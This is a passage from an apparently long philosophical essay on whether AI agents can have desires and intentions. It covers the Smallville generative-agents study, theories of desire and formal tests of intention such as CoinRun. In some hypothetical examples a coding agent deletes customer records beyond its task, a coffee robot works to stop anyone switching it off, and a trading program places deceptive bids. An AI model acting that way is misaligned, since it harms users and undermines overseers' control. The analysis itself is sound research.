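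The weakest of the three explanations is that training rewards accuracy directly, so models become good at representing facts, but nothing in training gives them desires. Othello-GPT learned to represent the board because doing so helped it predict moves, not because anyone rewarded it for representing the board. Goldstein and Levinstein likewise note that ordinary language models first learn to continue text plausibly, which puts no direct pressure on them to represent the truth. If knowledge can develop because it is useful for something else, goals might too. Later training also often rewards results more directly than it rewards accurate beliefs, as when Byrd's trading program earned reward for its profits.

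The explanation is partly right, though, because accurate information is useful for almost any task. A model trained to win at Othello and one trained to lose would both benefit from knowing where the discs are, so we can expect either to represent the board, even if we don't know which one we have. We can't predict the model's goal in the same way. Smith and colleagues point out that a model is unlikely to be aiming to "reduce training loss", meaning make fewer errors by the measure used in training, so we can't assume it wants whatever training rewarded. Similarly, a fox chasing a rabbit isn't thinking about its descendants, even though evolution favours animals that leave more of them.

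### The case for treating them alike

On an interpretationist view, it makes little sense to say that a machine has beliefs and then ask separately whether it has desires. Goldstein and Levinstein quote the philosopher Robert Stalnaker, who defines each in terms of the other. To want something is to be disposed to act in ways that would bring it about if your beliefs were true. To believe something is to be disposed to act in ways that would satisfy your desires if that belief and your others were true. Suppose Tom leaves his umbrella at home. He may think it won't rain, or he may expect rain and enjoy getting wet. We can't tell from his behaviour what he believes without assuming something about what he wants.

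The same goes for Othello-GPT. After an edit, the model changed its moves to ones that were legal on the new board, and Li and colleagues took this as evidence that its picture of the board had changed. Their inference assumes that the model is producing legal moves. If it were trying to produce illegal ones, the same moves would suggest that it had the board wrong. So someone who accepts this evidence of knowledge but doubts that the model has desires is already assuming that it has something like an aim.

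Perhaps desire has an undemanding version too, namely goal-directedness. Chalmers, in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, argues that language models have "quasi-beliefs" and "quasi-desires". A system has a quasi-desire if its behaviour makes sense as the behaviour of something with that desire, whether or not the desire is real, and he treats quasi-beliefs the same way. Congdon (2025), in *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors*, objects that even the early chatbot ELIZA would then quasi-desire to know more about the person it was talking to. The objection is fair, but an undemanding version of knowledge has the same fault. A thermostat holds information about a room's temperature and also tends to correct that temperature. Anyone willing to say it knows the room is cold has no good reason not to say it wants the room warmer.

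More demanding accounts may also treat belief and desire alike. *AI Wellbeing* concludes that, on a wide range of theories, agents built from language models can have both. A sceptic could accept that the two go together but deny that such agents have either.

So there seems to be no deep reason why a machine could know things but never want anything. But there is still a practical difference that is important for guilt. An agent pursuing any goal has reason to learn about many of the effects of its actions, but it aims at only a few of them. Suppose a company tells a coding agent to speed up its website, and the agent deletes old customer records to free up space. It may have used information about what was in the records, and its behaviour may show that it was aiming for a faster website. Neither suggests that it wanted the customers to lose their data. The same would be true of a human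 engineer, so we find more knowledge of harm than desire for it in machines partly for the same reason we do in people.

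## The agent that planned a party: what would make a machine's desire genuine

A coding agent can want customers to lose their data only if it can want anything at all. In *AI Wellbeing*, the philosophers Simon Goldstein and Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini argue that some AI agents can want things. Their main example is a simulated café worker who organised a Valentine's Day party. She is a convenient example because her program stored her goals and memories as English sentences, so we can read them.

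### How the party happened

In *Generative Agents*, Park, Morris and colleagues (2023) created a simulated town called Smallville with 25 inhabitants. Each inhabitant is a program that repeatedly queries the language model then behind ChatGPT. The researchers wrote a paragraph about each character's job and relationships, and the program saved each phrase as a separate memory. One character, Isabella Rodriguez, who works at Hobbs Cafe, also started with the intention of holding a party there from 5 to 7 p.m. on 14 February.

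The program then dealt with her goal as follows.

1. It kept a dated list, the memory stream, of everything Isabella did or noticed. Her intention to hold a party went into the same list as observations such as "The refrigerator is empty."
2. The list was too long for the language model to read at once, so the program scored each memory by adding together its recency, importance and relevance, each rescaled to run from 0 to 1. Recency fell by 0.5% for every hour of game time since the program had last retrieved the memory. The language model rated importance from 1 to 10, giving 2 to cleaning a room and 8 to asking someone on a date. Relevance measured how close the memory was in meaning to the current situation. The memories with the highest scores went into the model's prompt.
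3. Two or three times a day, the program asked the model to draw general conclusions from recent memories, such as what a character cared about, and saved those too.
4. Each day the model wrote a rough plan, then broke it down into hours and finally into steps of 5 to 15 minutes.
5. As the day went on, the program told the model what Isabella could see and asked whether she should carry on with her plan or react.

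A goal could stay influential for a long time under this system because its recency score rose again whenever the program retrieved it, and because it could shape plans that the program then saved as further memories.

On 13 February Isabella decorated the café with help from her friend Maria. The researchers had given Maria a crush on another resident, Klaus, and that night she invited him to the party. Park and colleagues found that 12 other characters had heard about the party by the end of the simulation, and five of them came. (Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini overstate this when they write that Isabella met every resident.) The researchers interviewed the seven who stayed away. Three mentioned other commitments, and four said they were interested but had made no plans to go.

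Words like "invited" and "interested" are shorthand here. The researchers compare their agents to animated Disney characters, and deny that the agents' behaviour implies "genuine agency".

### Six theories of desire

People show that they want something in several ways. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of Nora, who wants tea. She tends to make herself some, enjoys the thought of it, keeps thinking about it and judges that it would be a good idea. Philosophers disagree about which of these makes her state a desire. The disagreement rarely matters for human beings, because the signs normally occur together, but Isabella shows some of them without the others.

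| Theory | An agent wants a party if | Does Isabella? | What would change the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action | It is disposed to do whatever it believes is likely to bring the party about | Largely yes | She gives up at the first obstacle |
| Interpretation | Its behaviour makes good sense as that of a rational agent who wants the party | Yes, over two days | Her behaviour stops making sense over a longer period |
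| Representation | It has an internal state that represents the party and moves it to bring the party about | Probably | Deleting the goal from her memory makes no difference |
| Pleasure | It is disposed to feel pleasure when the party seems to be happening, and displeasure when it doesn't | No evidence that she does | Good evidence that she has feelings |
| Goodness | It believes the party is good, or the party appears good to it | Unclear | Evidence that her plans depend on how good things seem to her |
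| Reward | It uses representations of the party to drive reward-based learning | No | The party's success or failure changes her later tendencies |

The action theory is the most widely held. In its simplest form it requires only a disposition to bring something about, which would mean that a woman who stutters wants to stutter. The version in the table avoids this by including the agent's beliefs. Isabella does well on it because she did several things that would help the party happen, and nobody had listed them for her. A stricter test would put an obstacle in her way. When a user changes the status of her stove to "burning", she turns it off and makes her breakfast again. If a user closed the café on the 13th, an agent that wanted a party ought to look for another room.

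Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini support the interpretationist verdict by pointing out that without the goal of a party, little would connect all the conversations Isabella had. But people see goals very easily. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* describes a classic experiment in which people watched an animation of triangles and circles and saw a story of pursuit and escape. Isabella's goal makes a good story afterwards, but it also helps us predict where she will be at 5 p.m. on the 14th.

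For a representationalist, the obvious candidate for Isabella's desire is the stored intention. *Can AI systems have free will?* (List, 2025) gives a useful test for whether such a state causes an action: the agent would not act without the state, and would still act with it in similar circumstances. We could apply this test by rerunning the two days without the intention, then again with the intention restored and some irrelevant detail changed, such as the weather. Presumably there would be no party in the first rerun and a party in the second.

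Isabella has a weaker claim to desire on the pleasure theory. The philosopher Galen Strawson, who defends a version of it, thinks a creature could have desires even if it had no tendency to act, as long as it could feel pleasure and displeasure. On his view, the afternoon Isabella spent decorating doesn't show that she wanted the party. We also can't rely on what the characters say about their feelings. Eddy, a music student in the town, tells his father he is having "so much fun" with a composition, but a language model would write that line for a keen student whether or not anyone felt pleasure.

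Isabella's case is less clear on the theory that desiring something means seeing it as good. She speaks warmly of planning events, but she might do so only because the model writes in character. The theory also has trouble with animals, since rats seem to want to get away from cats yet probably don't represent anything as good. If rats can want things without doing so, it would be unfair to require it of Isabella.

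Timothy Schroeder draws on neuroscience to argue that the brain's dopamine-releasing reward system underlies the actions, pleasures and thoughts we associate with desire, and that its essential role is to drive a kind of unconscious learning. Isabella doesn't meet this condition because the language model didn't change during the simulation. If nobody had come to the party, the program would have saved a sentence about it, and the model might have planned differently next time, but no reward or penalty would have altered its tendencies. Byrd's trading program comes closer, since its profits did alter its tendencies during training. It may seem odd to attribute desires to a simple trading program and not to Isabella. Critics have raised a similar objection, that the theory implies a creature could want sunny days without ever acting on the desire or feeling anything about the weather.

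Some philosophers say that an agent has a desire if it shows enough of the usual signs. On that view Isabella is a borderline case, and how we classify her depends on how many signs we require.

### The argument in "AI Wellbeing"

Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini accept that a pleasure theory of desire would probably rule out desires in an agent that isn't conscious. But they think most theories support the view that agents like Isabella have desires. They identify her desire for the party with a sentence in her memory saying that she has it, and her beliefs with other stored sentences. Some representationalists hold that people think in an inner language, and Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini write that for these agents that language is English. They chose Isabella over a language model on its own because her stored goals make her behaviour more regular.

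Their conclusion surprises many people, and they know a critic could reply that if our theories imply that a character in a video game has desires, perhaps the theories are wrong. They answer that we shouldn't revise a theory just because we dislike what it implies. They say a critic should instead propose an extra condition on having a mind, and show that it has some independent support and doesn't lead to absurd results elsewhere.

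This is a fair demand, but the agreement between theories is weaker evidence than it looks. Philosophers developed these theories mainly by thinking about humans and other animals, whose desires usually involve feelings as well as actions. A theory could omit something essential and still give the right answer about all of them. It would go wrong only when applied to something like Isabella, so its success with animals doesn't show that it is right about her.

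It also seems odd to identify a desire with a sentence that says the agent has it. Such a sentence looks more like a belief about a desire, which can be false. A man may sincerely believe that he wants to learn the piano and never try to play. Isabella's sentence could be a desire if it shaped her plans, and it seems to have done so. The four guests who said they were interested but made no plans are harder to classify. Their conduct casts doubt on whether they wanted to go, though plenty of human guests behave the same way.

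Bradley (2025), in *Cognitive representation and AI wellbeing*, argues that both the behaviour and the architecture of these agents cast doubt on whether they have the relevant mental states. *Are current AI systems capable of well-being?* (2025) also objects that the leading theories of wellbeing don't imply that current systems have it. Park and colleagues report an exchange that supports such doubts. A character called Tom said he wasn't sure there was a Valentine's Day party, but remembered that he needed to discuss the local election with Isabella at the party. The program had retrieved his memory of planning the conversation but not his memory of hearing about the party. A forgetful person might make a similar mistake, so one such mistake doesn't show that Tom has no beliefs. But if most of his answers were like this, it would be hard to interpret him as rational.

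### Goals that come from somebody else

Isabella wanted a party because the researchers wrote that she did, but the desire could still be her own, as an employee can make his manager's goal his own. The researchers also left much for her to work out. Nobody told her to decorate the café, or told Maria to invite Klaus. If Isabella came to want decorations because they would make a better party, her own planning produced that desire.

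It is more troubling that a user of the simulation can replace a character's goals so easily, by typing an instruction as the character's "inner voice". In one of the researchers' examples, John Lin is planning to vote for Sam Moore. In another, a user told John in this way that he was going to run for mayor against Sam, and John decided to run and told his wife and son. We would think a man very suggestible if he changed his mind like that, but once he was out campaigning we would probably accept that he wanted to be mayor. The ease of the change is a better reason to blame whoever planted the goal than to deny that John has it.

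The American philosopher John Searle raised a deeper objection, about what a machine's states mean. When Nora thinks about tea, her thought is about tea whether or not anyone interprets it. The word "tea" on her shopping list is about tea only because people use the word that way, so it has what Searle called derived intentionality. He argued that a computer's states are like the list, and that any meaning they seem to have comes from the people who program and use it. On this view, the sentence in Isabella's memory is not a desire for a party, because its meaning also comes from people.

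One reply is that a shopping list does nothing until somebody reads it, whereas the program would keep acting on Isabella's sentence even if every human disappeared. Searle could answer that the program would only be swapping symbols for other symbols. That is fairly convincing for Smallville, where the café is just data that people interpret as a café. It is less convincing for a robot that spreads fertiliser on a real field, because the robot's states guide it around things that exist whether or not anyone interprets them.

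Dennett replied differently, arguing that human intentionality is derived too, because natural selection shaped our brains to serve certain functions, much as engineers shape a machine. If derived meaning can't be real, then ours isn't real either. A defender of Searle can answer that evolution has no thoughts, so we couldn't have borrowed ours from it. Still, the comparison shows that a state produced by a design process can be about something.

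Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini propose that a thing has no mind of its own if all its behaviour is explained by someone else's beliefs and desires about what it does. A marionette can behave in very complicated ways, but the puppeteer's beliefs and desires explain each movement. The researchers do not seem to have controlled Isabella in this way, since they had no beliefs about most of her individual actions.

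The test needs some refinement. A soldier under close command might make every move because of what his officer wants, yet he obviously has a mind. We could say that his own beliefs and desires also explain his movements, but then we would have to know whether something has beliefs and desires before we could apply the test. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini also use the test to deny that companies really have beliefs and desires, because employees decide each thing a company does. A court that relied on it would have to rethink how it judges companies as well as machines.

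### Playing a part

The language model may control Isabella the way a novelist controls a character, by working out what a friendly café worker would do next. If so, the model needn't want a party any more than the author of a murder mystery wants someone dead.

Park and colleagues' evaluation of the characters doesn't rule this out. They asked 100 people to rank answers to interview questions by believability, and the full system did better than people paid to answer as the characters. Those people had watched a replay of a character's life and then written in its voice. Someone answering as Isabella could write convincingly about the party while wanting only to finish and get paid. Believable answers are therefore poor evidence that whoever produced them had the character's desires.

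Some of what Isabella did may also be better explained by a tendency of the underlying model than by anything she was supposed to want. Other residents suggested that she add a Shakespeare reading or a professional networking event to her party. These didn't suit her interests, but she rarely said no, and she later told an interviewer that she was very interested in literature. The researchers suspect that she went along because the model had been trained to follow instructions, which seems to have made all the characters polite and cooperative.

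It is hard to say whether the model has desires of its own. *Probing the Preferences of a Language Model* (2025) tries to find out by comparing the preferences that models stated with the choices they made. The two agreed to some extent, more in some models than in others, but the responses were inconsistent when the researchers varied the conditions.

Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini reply that if the model has the desires instead of Isabella, then some AI system still has desires. That is enough for their purposes, but someone judging guilt also needs to know which system wanted the harm, because a model that wants only to write a convincing villain doesn't share the villain's aim.

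Role play is a weaker excuse when the actions are real. An actor playing a murderer would stop if he found out that someone had swapped his fake knife for a real one, because he has desires of his own that override the part. A language model playing a thief might have access to a real bank account. If it kept emptying the account after learning that the money was real, and adjusted its methods when the bank put obstacles in its way, it would matter much less that it was playing a part. On the action theory at least, it would want to take the money.

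### Feeling and having something at stake

Perhaps only conscious beings can want anything. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini reply that someone could want to do her duty without taking pleasure in it. They add that if aliens arrived, we could plausibly learn that they had beliefs before we knew whether they were conscious. Neither example is decisive. The dutiful person shows that a particular desire can exist without pleasure, but she can still feel things, so she doesn't show that a being with no feelings could have desires. We might credit the aliens with beliefs partly because we would assume they were conscious.

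The two philosophers also think that Isabella might be conscious. According to global workspace theory, a mental state is conscious when the mind broadcasts it to many of its systems, and they suggest that her memory stream may already do this. Many people would reject the theory rather than accept that a searchable list of sentences could be enough for consciousness.

Much of this debate is about wellbeing, which is a separate issue from desire. In *Is consciousness required for AI welfare?*, Veit defends the view that welfare requires consciousness, and argues that Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini's position has worse implications than the one they reject. He could be right even if Isabella wants a party. She might have a goal and act on it, yet feel nothing, so that nothing can be good or bad for her. Guilt depends on what an agent does to others, so we can't assume that it requires the agent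 to have a welfare of its own.

Writers on wellbeing sometimes use "genuine desire" narrowly, to exclude compulsions. The philosopher Warren Quinn imagined being in a state that disposed him to turn on any radio he saw, though he found nothing appealing about having it on. Many would deny that he really wanted to turn the radios on. The abstract of a talk called *AI Welfare and the Problem of Genuine Desire* considers whether the difference might lie in conscious experience, which could exclude machines. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini suggest that it lies in reasoning. The man with the radios has no further aim, whereas Isabella decorates because she has worked out that it will help the party. The distinction bears on guilt because we usually blame people less for compulsive behaviour, and on this account a machine that plans is not acting from compulsion.

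Another objection is that Isabella has nothing to lose. If nobody had come to her party, she would have gone to bed and made a new plan in the morning. *Desire homuncularism*, the abstract of another talk, describes a similar case, AlphaGo, the program that beat the best human players at the board game Go. It had a complex model of the game, but its goal referred to so little that the speaker compares it to a thermostat's. Modern language models may also be, in the philosopher Keith Frankish's phrase, "cognitively rich but conatively bankrupt". The talk contrasts them with minds in which caring is spread through many parts and builds up from below.

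Isabella's goal is more detailed than AlphaGo's, since it involves a time, a place and a group of friends, but the detail doesn't answer the objection that she has no needs. A better reply is that people often want things that don't affect their own lives, as when a viewer wants a particular stranger to win a quiz show. The viewer does have needs, and perhaps nobody could care about a stranger without first caring about food and safety. But this is a claim about how creatures like us come to have desires, and it doesn't obviously apply to a machine that acquired its goals in another way.

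### How far evidence can settle it

List thinks we should treat the question of whether a machine has desires much as we treat other scientific questions. He defines a desire as a representation of a state of affairs to be achieved, or as a ranking of such states. Unlike Dennett, he treats the success of the intentional stance only as evidence that a system has desires, just as a driving licence is evidence that someone can drive but isn't the ability itself. If we can't explain a system well without mentioning its goals, we have reason to think the goals are real, just as physicists believe in gravity because it explains how things move.

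List replies to the objection that the system is only running an algorithm. At one level of description, he says, a human being is only a collection of cells, but we still need to mention people's aims to explain why they vote as they do. Similarly, an engineer could describe every calculation behind Isabella's afternoon without noticing that it was leading up to a party.

List also quotes Levinstein and Herrmann's view that whether AI systems have beliefs is "largely an empirical matter", and he extends this to other stable mental states. Their argument works better for beliefs than for desires, since an accurate picture of the world is useful whatever a system is trying to do. The case for desire has to rest on whether goals explain what the system does.

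We can find out by experiment whether Isabella would look for another room if the café closed, and whether the party would still happen without the stored sentence. We can also read all her memories in plain English and her plans to the minute. But philosophers who agree on all these facts can still disagree about whether she wants a party, because experiments don't settle which theory of desire to use. Experiments are still worth doing, since for other machines we often lack the facts as well.

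### What it would take to want harm

If the researchers had written that Isabella wanted to humiliate Maria, the program would have stored, retrieved and planned around that goal in the same way, unless the model's tendency to produce polite text interfered. Anyone who accepts that Isabella wants a party should accept that, in this case, she would want to humiliate Maria. A desire to harm is an ordinary desire with a particular object. To have one, an agent must be able to represent somebody as worse off, and that outcome must be part of what it is trying to bring about.

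An agent could also come to want a harm that nobody wrote into its description. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy says that most philosophers see little mystery in how we acquire desires for means. An agent that wants something will tend to want whatever it concludes would help bring that about. Suppose Maria has booked the café for a study group at five o'clock on the 14th. Isabella might conclude that the party can go ahead only if Maria is too embarrassed to come, and spread a rumour about her. She would then resemble the man who made a noise because he wanted his neighbour's flat. If Maria cancelled her booking, Isabella would have no more reason to spread the rumour, unless she also wanted to humiliate Maria for its own sake.

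If the plan contained only "get the café back for the 14th", and the model never considered how Maria would feel, Isabella would still have caused the harm, but it would be hard to say she wanted it. To find out whether she did, we would look for Maria's embarrassment in the reasoning behind the plan, and check whether the plan changed when it seemed unlikely to embarrass her.

The theories of desire also differ on how cruel a desire to harm must be. On the pleasure theory, Isabella would have to be disposed to enjoy Maria's humiliation, and on the goodness theory it would have to seem good to her. On the action theory, she need only be disposed to bring it about. An agent could therefore aim at a harm without the enjoyment or approval we associate with cruelty. Criminal liability doesn't usually depend on whether a killer enjoyed the death, so such an agent could come close to having what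 the Model Penal Code calls purpose. But the Code's test is whether the harm was the person's "conscious object", and a judge who took "conscious" to require experience would still have to decide whether the agent had any.

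## The arsonist and the chatbot: a test for reading intention from behaviour

To find out whether Isabella wanted to embarrass Maria, we would check whether she changed her plan once it seemed unlikely to embarrass anyone. Computer scientists have turned checks of this kind into exact definitions of intention that don't mention feelings. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) gives the most developed one. In one of its examples, Alice waters her plants, and they grow. Under this definition, she intends their growth because she would no longer want to water them if they were certain to grow anyway.

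The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intention* (2009) distinguishes intending to do something in the future, doing something intentionally, and the further intention with which someone acts. A man may intend to burn down his garage next week, strike a match intentionally, or strike it with the intention of burning down the garage. The formal definitions deal with the last kind, the agent's reason for acting.

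### Louis and the lunch table

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner (2018), in *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility*, describe a situation with a causal model, which is a list of variables, such as whether a bomb goes off and whether someone dies, with equations for how each depends on the others. They add the agent's estimate of how likely everything is, and a utility function, which gives each possible course of events a number for how much the agent prefers it. They assume that the agent does whatever has the highest expected utility, the average of these numbers weighted by their probabilities. The utility function takes the place of desire, but the agent doesn't have to feel anything.

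Their starting idea is that someone intends a result if he would not have acted had his action made no difference to it. Louis will inherit money if his cousin Rufus dies, so he plants a bomb at the table where Rufus is having lunch with Sibella. Rufus's death is worth 100 units to him, and Sibella's is worth nothing. Louis would not plant the bomb if Rufus were about to die of a heart attack anyway, so he intends to kill Rufus. He doesn't intend to kill Sibella, because he would still plant it if she were about to die anyway.

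The simple rule fails if Louis wants them both dead and each death is worth 50 to him. If Rufus were going to die anyway, Louis would still plant the bomb to kill Sibella, and if Sibella were going to die anyway, he would still plant it to kill Rufus. The rule therefore implies that he intends neither death. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner avoid this problem by considering groups of results together. If both people were going to die anyway, Louis would have no reason to plant the bomb, so he intends both deaths.

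Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner also need to deal with actions that go wrong. Suppose a surgeon removes part of a cancer patient's lung because it is the only way to save him, and he dies. She operated to affect whether he lived, but she didn't intend his death. They therefore first identify the variables that the agent meant to affect, and then say that she intends the best result she considers possible for those variables. They admit that this sounds odd when success is unlikely, since somebody who buys a lottery ticket hopes to win five million dollars but doesn't exactly intend to.

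### Seven requirements

Ashton approached the problem from criminal law, and asked what a definition of intent for algorithms would need in order to fit what courts already do. His first list had twelve requirements, and he later reduced it to seven, which Ward and colleagues use as a checklist:

- The agent must foresee that its action could cause the result, which rules out freak accidents.
- The result has to be possible, but not likely. An assassin who fires from so far away that he will probably miss still intends to kill.
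- What counts is what the agent believes about causes and chances, even if it is mistaken.
- Intent doesn't depend on success. Someone who plants a fake bomb that an undercover police officer sold him as a real one still intends an explosion.
- An agent that intends an end also intends whatever it must bring about on the way.
- Nearly certain side effects can count as obliquely intended.
- An agent intends a future result of its future actions only if it is committed to acting that way.

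The requirement about means can lead to harsh results. Ashton mentions an English case from 1960 in which a man bribed a mayor to expose corruption. The court held that, despite his admirable motive, he had intended to corrupt a public official, because the bribe was his means of exposing corruption.

Ward and colleagues set out to meet all of these requirements except the one about side effects, because their definition covers only direct intention.

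### Bob's garage

Bob sets fire to his garage to collect the insurance, knowing that the fire will also destroy Alice's car. Under Ward and colleagues' definition, an agent intends an outcome if guaranteeing that outcome under some other action would make that action just as good for the agent as the one it chose. Their example of Bob has no numbers, but adding some makes the definition easier to follow. Suppose the payout is worth 100 to him, he doesn't care about the car, and setting the fire has no downside for him.

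Setting the fire is worth 100 to Bob. If Alice's car were going to be destroyed anyway, staying at home would still be worth 0, so he would still set the fire. He therefore doesn't intend the loss of the car. If he were going to get the payout anyway, staying at home would also be worth 100, so he would have no reason to prefer setting the fire. He therefore intends to get the payout.

Now suppose Bob has a grudge against Alice, and the loss of her car is worth another 10 to him, so the fire is worth 110. If the payout were guaranteed, staying at home would be worth only 100, and he would still set the fire for the extra 10. Staying at home would be worth 110 only if the payout and the loss of the car were both guaranteed, so by this test he intends both.

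The condition can be written like this:

EU(*a*) ≤ EU(*a′*, with *Y* fixed as *a* would have made it)

Here *a* is what the agent did, *a′* is an alternative, *Y* is a set of outcomes that includes the one we are asking about, and EU is expected utility. The agent intends the outcomes in *Y* if the condition holds for *Y* but not for any smaller subset of it.

This last part is the minimality condition. Without it, almost every side effect would count as intended. When Bob doesn't care about the car, guaranteeing both the payout and the car's loss makes staying at home worth 100. But guaranteeing the payout alone does the same, so the car's loss is unnecessary and does not count as intended.

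Setting a fire usually takes some trouble and involves some risk, which can change the result:

| Bob's situation | Setting the fire | No fire, payout guaranteed | No fire, car's loss guaranteed | No fire, both guaranteed | What he intends |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| He doesn't care about the car | 100 | 100 | 0 | 100 | Payout only |
| The car's loss is worth 10 to him | 110 | 100 | 10 | 110 | Both |
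| The same, but the fire costs him 20 | 90 | 100 | 10 | 110 | Payout only |
| The same, but the fire costs him 105 | 5 | 100 | 10 | 110 | Both |

When the fire costs him 20, Bob would be pleased to see the car burn, but he doesn't intend it. The insurance is reason enough to set the fire, and he would never go to that much trouble just for the car. When the fire costs him 105, the payout alone isn't worth it. He sets the fire only because it will also destroy the car, so he intends that too. These answers seem right if the question is about Bob's reasons for acting, but the answer for a cost of 20 looks wrong if the question is what he hoped would happen.

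The test also explains why means count as intended. If lightning were about to burn down the garage, Bob would get his money without setting a fire, so he intends the destruction of the garage, even if he is sorry to lose it. Ward and colleagues give the example of a robot that, to fetch coffee, has to find beans, stop anyone from switching it off and operate the espresso machine. If any of these things were going to happen anyway, the robot could skip that step, so it intends all of them.

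The full definition covers policies, which are rules for what to do in each situation, and accounts for chance. Suppose killing his target is worth 1,000 to the distant assassin, his shot has a one in a hundred chance of hitting, and the act of firing has a value of −1 to him. On average, firing is worth 10 minus 1, or 9. If the target were going to die anyway in exactly the cases where the shot would have hit, staying at home would be worth 10, so he would not fire. He therefore intends the death, even though it was unlikely.

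Looking at particular cases also solves a problem with Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's definition. A program that recommends videos might earn reward when the user watches them. It gets its best possible result when the user falls asleep with the app still running, but it can't cause that. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's definition implies that the program intends the user to watch only when he falls asleep, because the definition requires an intended result to be the best one possible. On Ward and colleagues' definition, the program intends him to watch when its choice of video determines whether he does, but not when he would have left the app running whatever it recommended.

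### Choosing the comparison and the description

The answer can depend on which alternative we compare with the agent's action. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner describe a man who can either save Tom and Jim, which would ruin his new shoes, or save George and keep his shoes clean. He values each life at 10, and subtracts 10.5 for ruined shoes and 1 for the trouble of either rescue. Saving George is therefore worth 9 to him and saving the other two 8.5, so he saves George.

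If we compare saving George with doing nothing, he intends only to save George, but if we compare it with saving Tom and Jim, he also intends to keep his shoes clean, because he would have saved those two if his shoes had been safe either way. His selfish reason shows up only when we compare what he did with what he ought to have done. Someone using the test to judge a machine would likewise have to decide what the machine ought to have done, which is partly a moral question.

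Whether an agent counts as intending a harm also depends on how finely we describe the outcome. In one version of the trolley problem, a runaway trolley is heading for five people, and an agent can divert it onto a loop of track where it will hit one man and stop. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner show that if the model has separate variables for hitting the man and for his death, the agent who diverts the trolley intends to hit him but not to kill him. If a single variable covers both, the agent intends his death. They think the single variable is right when the agent can't imagine hitting the man without killing him. This again raises Lord Hailsham's problem of deciding which consequences are inseparable from what someone set out to do.

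The same applies to the coding agent that deletes old customer records to make a website faster. If the records were going to disappear anyway, the agent would get the free space it needed without deleting them, so by this test it intends to remove them. But if the customers were going to lose access to their data anyway while the files still took up space, the agent would still delete the files, so it doesn't intend the customers' loss. A prosecutor who treated "destroying customers' data" as a single variable would therefore get a more damning answer than a defence lawyer who separated the files from the loss.

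Minimality can also exclude something that an agent plainly wants. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner imagine a student who will get good grades if she studies, and a job if she gets good grades. The grades and the job are worth 10 each to her, and studying costs her 1, so studying is worth 19. If the grades were guaranteed, she would get the job too, and not studying would be worth 20. If only the job were guaranteed, not studying would be worth 10. Guaranteeing the grades alone is enough to remove her reason to study, so she doesn't intend to get the job, even though it is worth as much to her as the grades.

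Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner can avoid this by adding a variable for the sense of accomplishment that good grades give her. She would then lose her reason to study if both that feeling and the job were guaranteed, but not if only one of them were, so under their definition she intends to get the job too. Ward and colleagues keep the minimality condition, so their definition has the same difficulty. Adding a variable is reasonable when we already know what the student wants, but less helpful when we are trying to find that out.

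### Watching what the agent does

The definition so far requires us to know the agent's utility function, which we can't look up for Bob, let alone for a language model. Ward and colleagues therefore give a second definition that relies only on behaviour. We guarantee an outcome in the real world and see whether the agent acts differently. If it does, and guaranteeing any smaller set of outcomes would not have changed its behaviour, the agent intended that outcome.

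They prove that the two definitions agree under two conditions. The agent must be robustly optimal, meaning that it does what is best by its own utility function however we change its surroundings. It must also perform the action we are investigating only when that action is strictly better than the alternative.

Bob's case shows how the proof works. Suppose we guarantee the payout and he stays at home. The guarantee hasn't changed how much the fire is worth to him, because the fire would have produced the payout anyway. If he always does what is best for him, staying at home must have become at least as good as setting the fire, which is the condition in the first definition. Conversely, if staying at home has become at least as good, Bob will stay at home, assuming he sets fires only when he strictly gains from them. Without that assumption he might set the fire anyway, since both choices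 are worth 100 to him, and we would wrongly conclude that he wasn't after the money.

The proof doesn't cover agents that fall short of these conditions, as every human being does. Someone might set the fire out of habit, or because he has forgotten that the insurer is going to pay. Simple devices can also pass the behavioural test. A thermostat turns off the heating if the sun is going to warm the room anyway, so by this test it intends the room to be warm. Ward and colleagues accept that their behavioural definition covers a very broad range of systems, but say it becomes more appropriate the better we can describe a system as a rational agent. Interpretationists say something similar about beliefs and desires.

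With a machine, we can often carry out the experiment, because engineers can usually restart a program from the same point, change one thing and run it again. A jury has to imagine what Bob would have done, because nobody can take him back to the night of the fire and promise him the money.

### The agent that ignored the coin

Ward and colleagues apply the behavioural test to CoinRun, a two-dimensional video game in which the player avoids enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. Other researchers had trained an agent to play it by reinforcement learning. In training, the agent always started at the left end of the level, and the coin was always at the right end. When the researchers later moved the coin, the agent ignored it and kept going to the end of the level, even when the coin was directly in front of it.

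The agent's behaviour didn't change even when the coin was almost guaranteed, so by the test it had not intended to get the coin. Ward and colleagues note that they could not check every set of outcomes that includes the coin. The result shows that getting the coin was not a sufficient reason by itself for the agent to go to the end, though it may still have played a part. They also trained an agent on levels where the coin could be anywhere. This agent went to the coin wherever it was and stopped heading for the end when the coin was right in front of it, so it did intend to get the coin.

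Anyone who had watched only the original levels would have thought that both agents were after the coin. The first agent was rewarded in training for collecting coins, so its case is good evidence that we can't read an agent's aim from its reward. Its actual aim is less clear. The researchers describe its goal as reaching the end of the level, but it may only have learned to keep moving right. To find out, we would have to guarantee that it reached the end and see whether it stopped.

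The result of a test like this also depends on whether we let the system learn from the change. If the researchers had retrained the first agent with the coin in its new place, it would probably have learned to collect the coin. We would learn something about the training method from that, but a judge would want to know what the agent was aiming at when it acted, so we should test it as it was then, without retraining.

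We can use the same method to tell the two copper traders apart. If someone had promised Nadia all the copper she wanted at her price, she would have had no reason to place her large bids. Coscia would still have placed his, because he never wanted the copper. If the price had been about to rise anyway, Coscia would have had no reason to place his large bids, since he placed them only to push the price up.

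Byrd's trading program is a harder case. It chose its actions using estimates it had formed in training. If we put it in a market where the price was going to rise anyway, it might keep placing misleading bids because they had worked before. If it did, the behavioural test would imply that it had not intended to move the price. That fits the earlier suspicion that nothing inside the program represented its deception, although its bids would mislead other traders just as much.

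### What GPT-4 did

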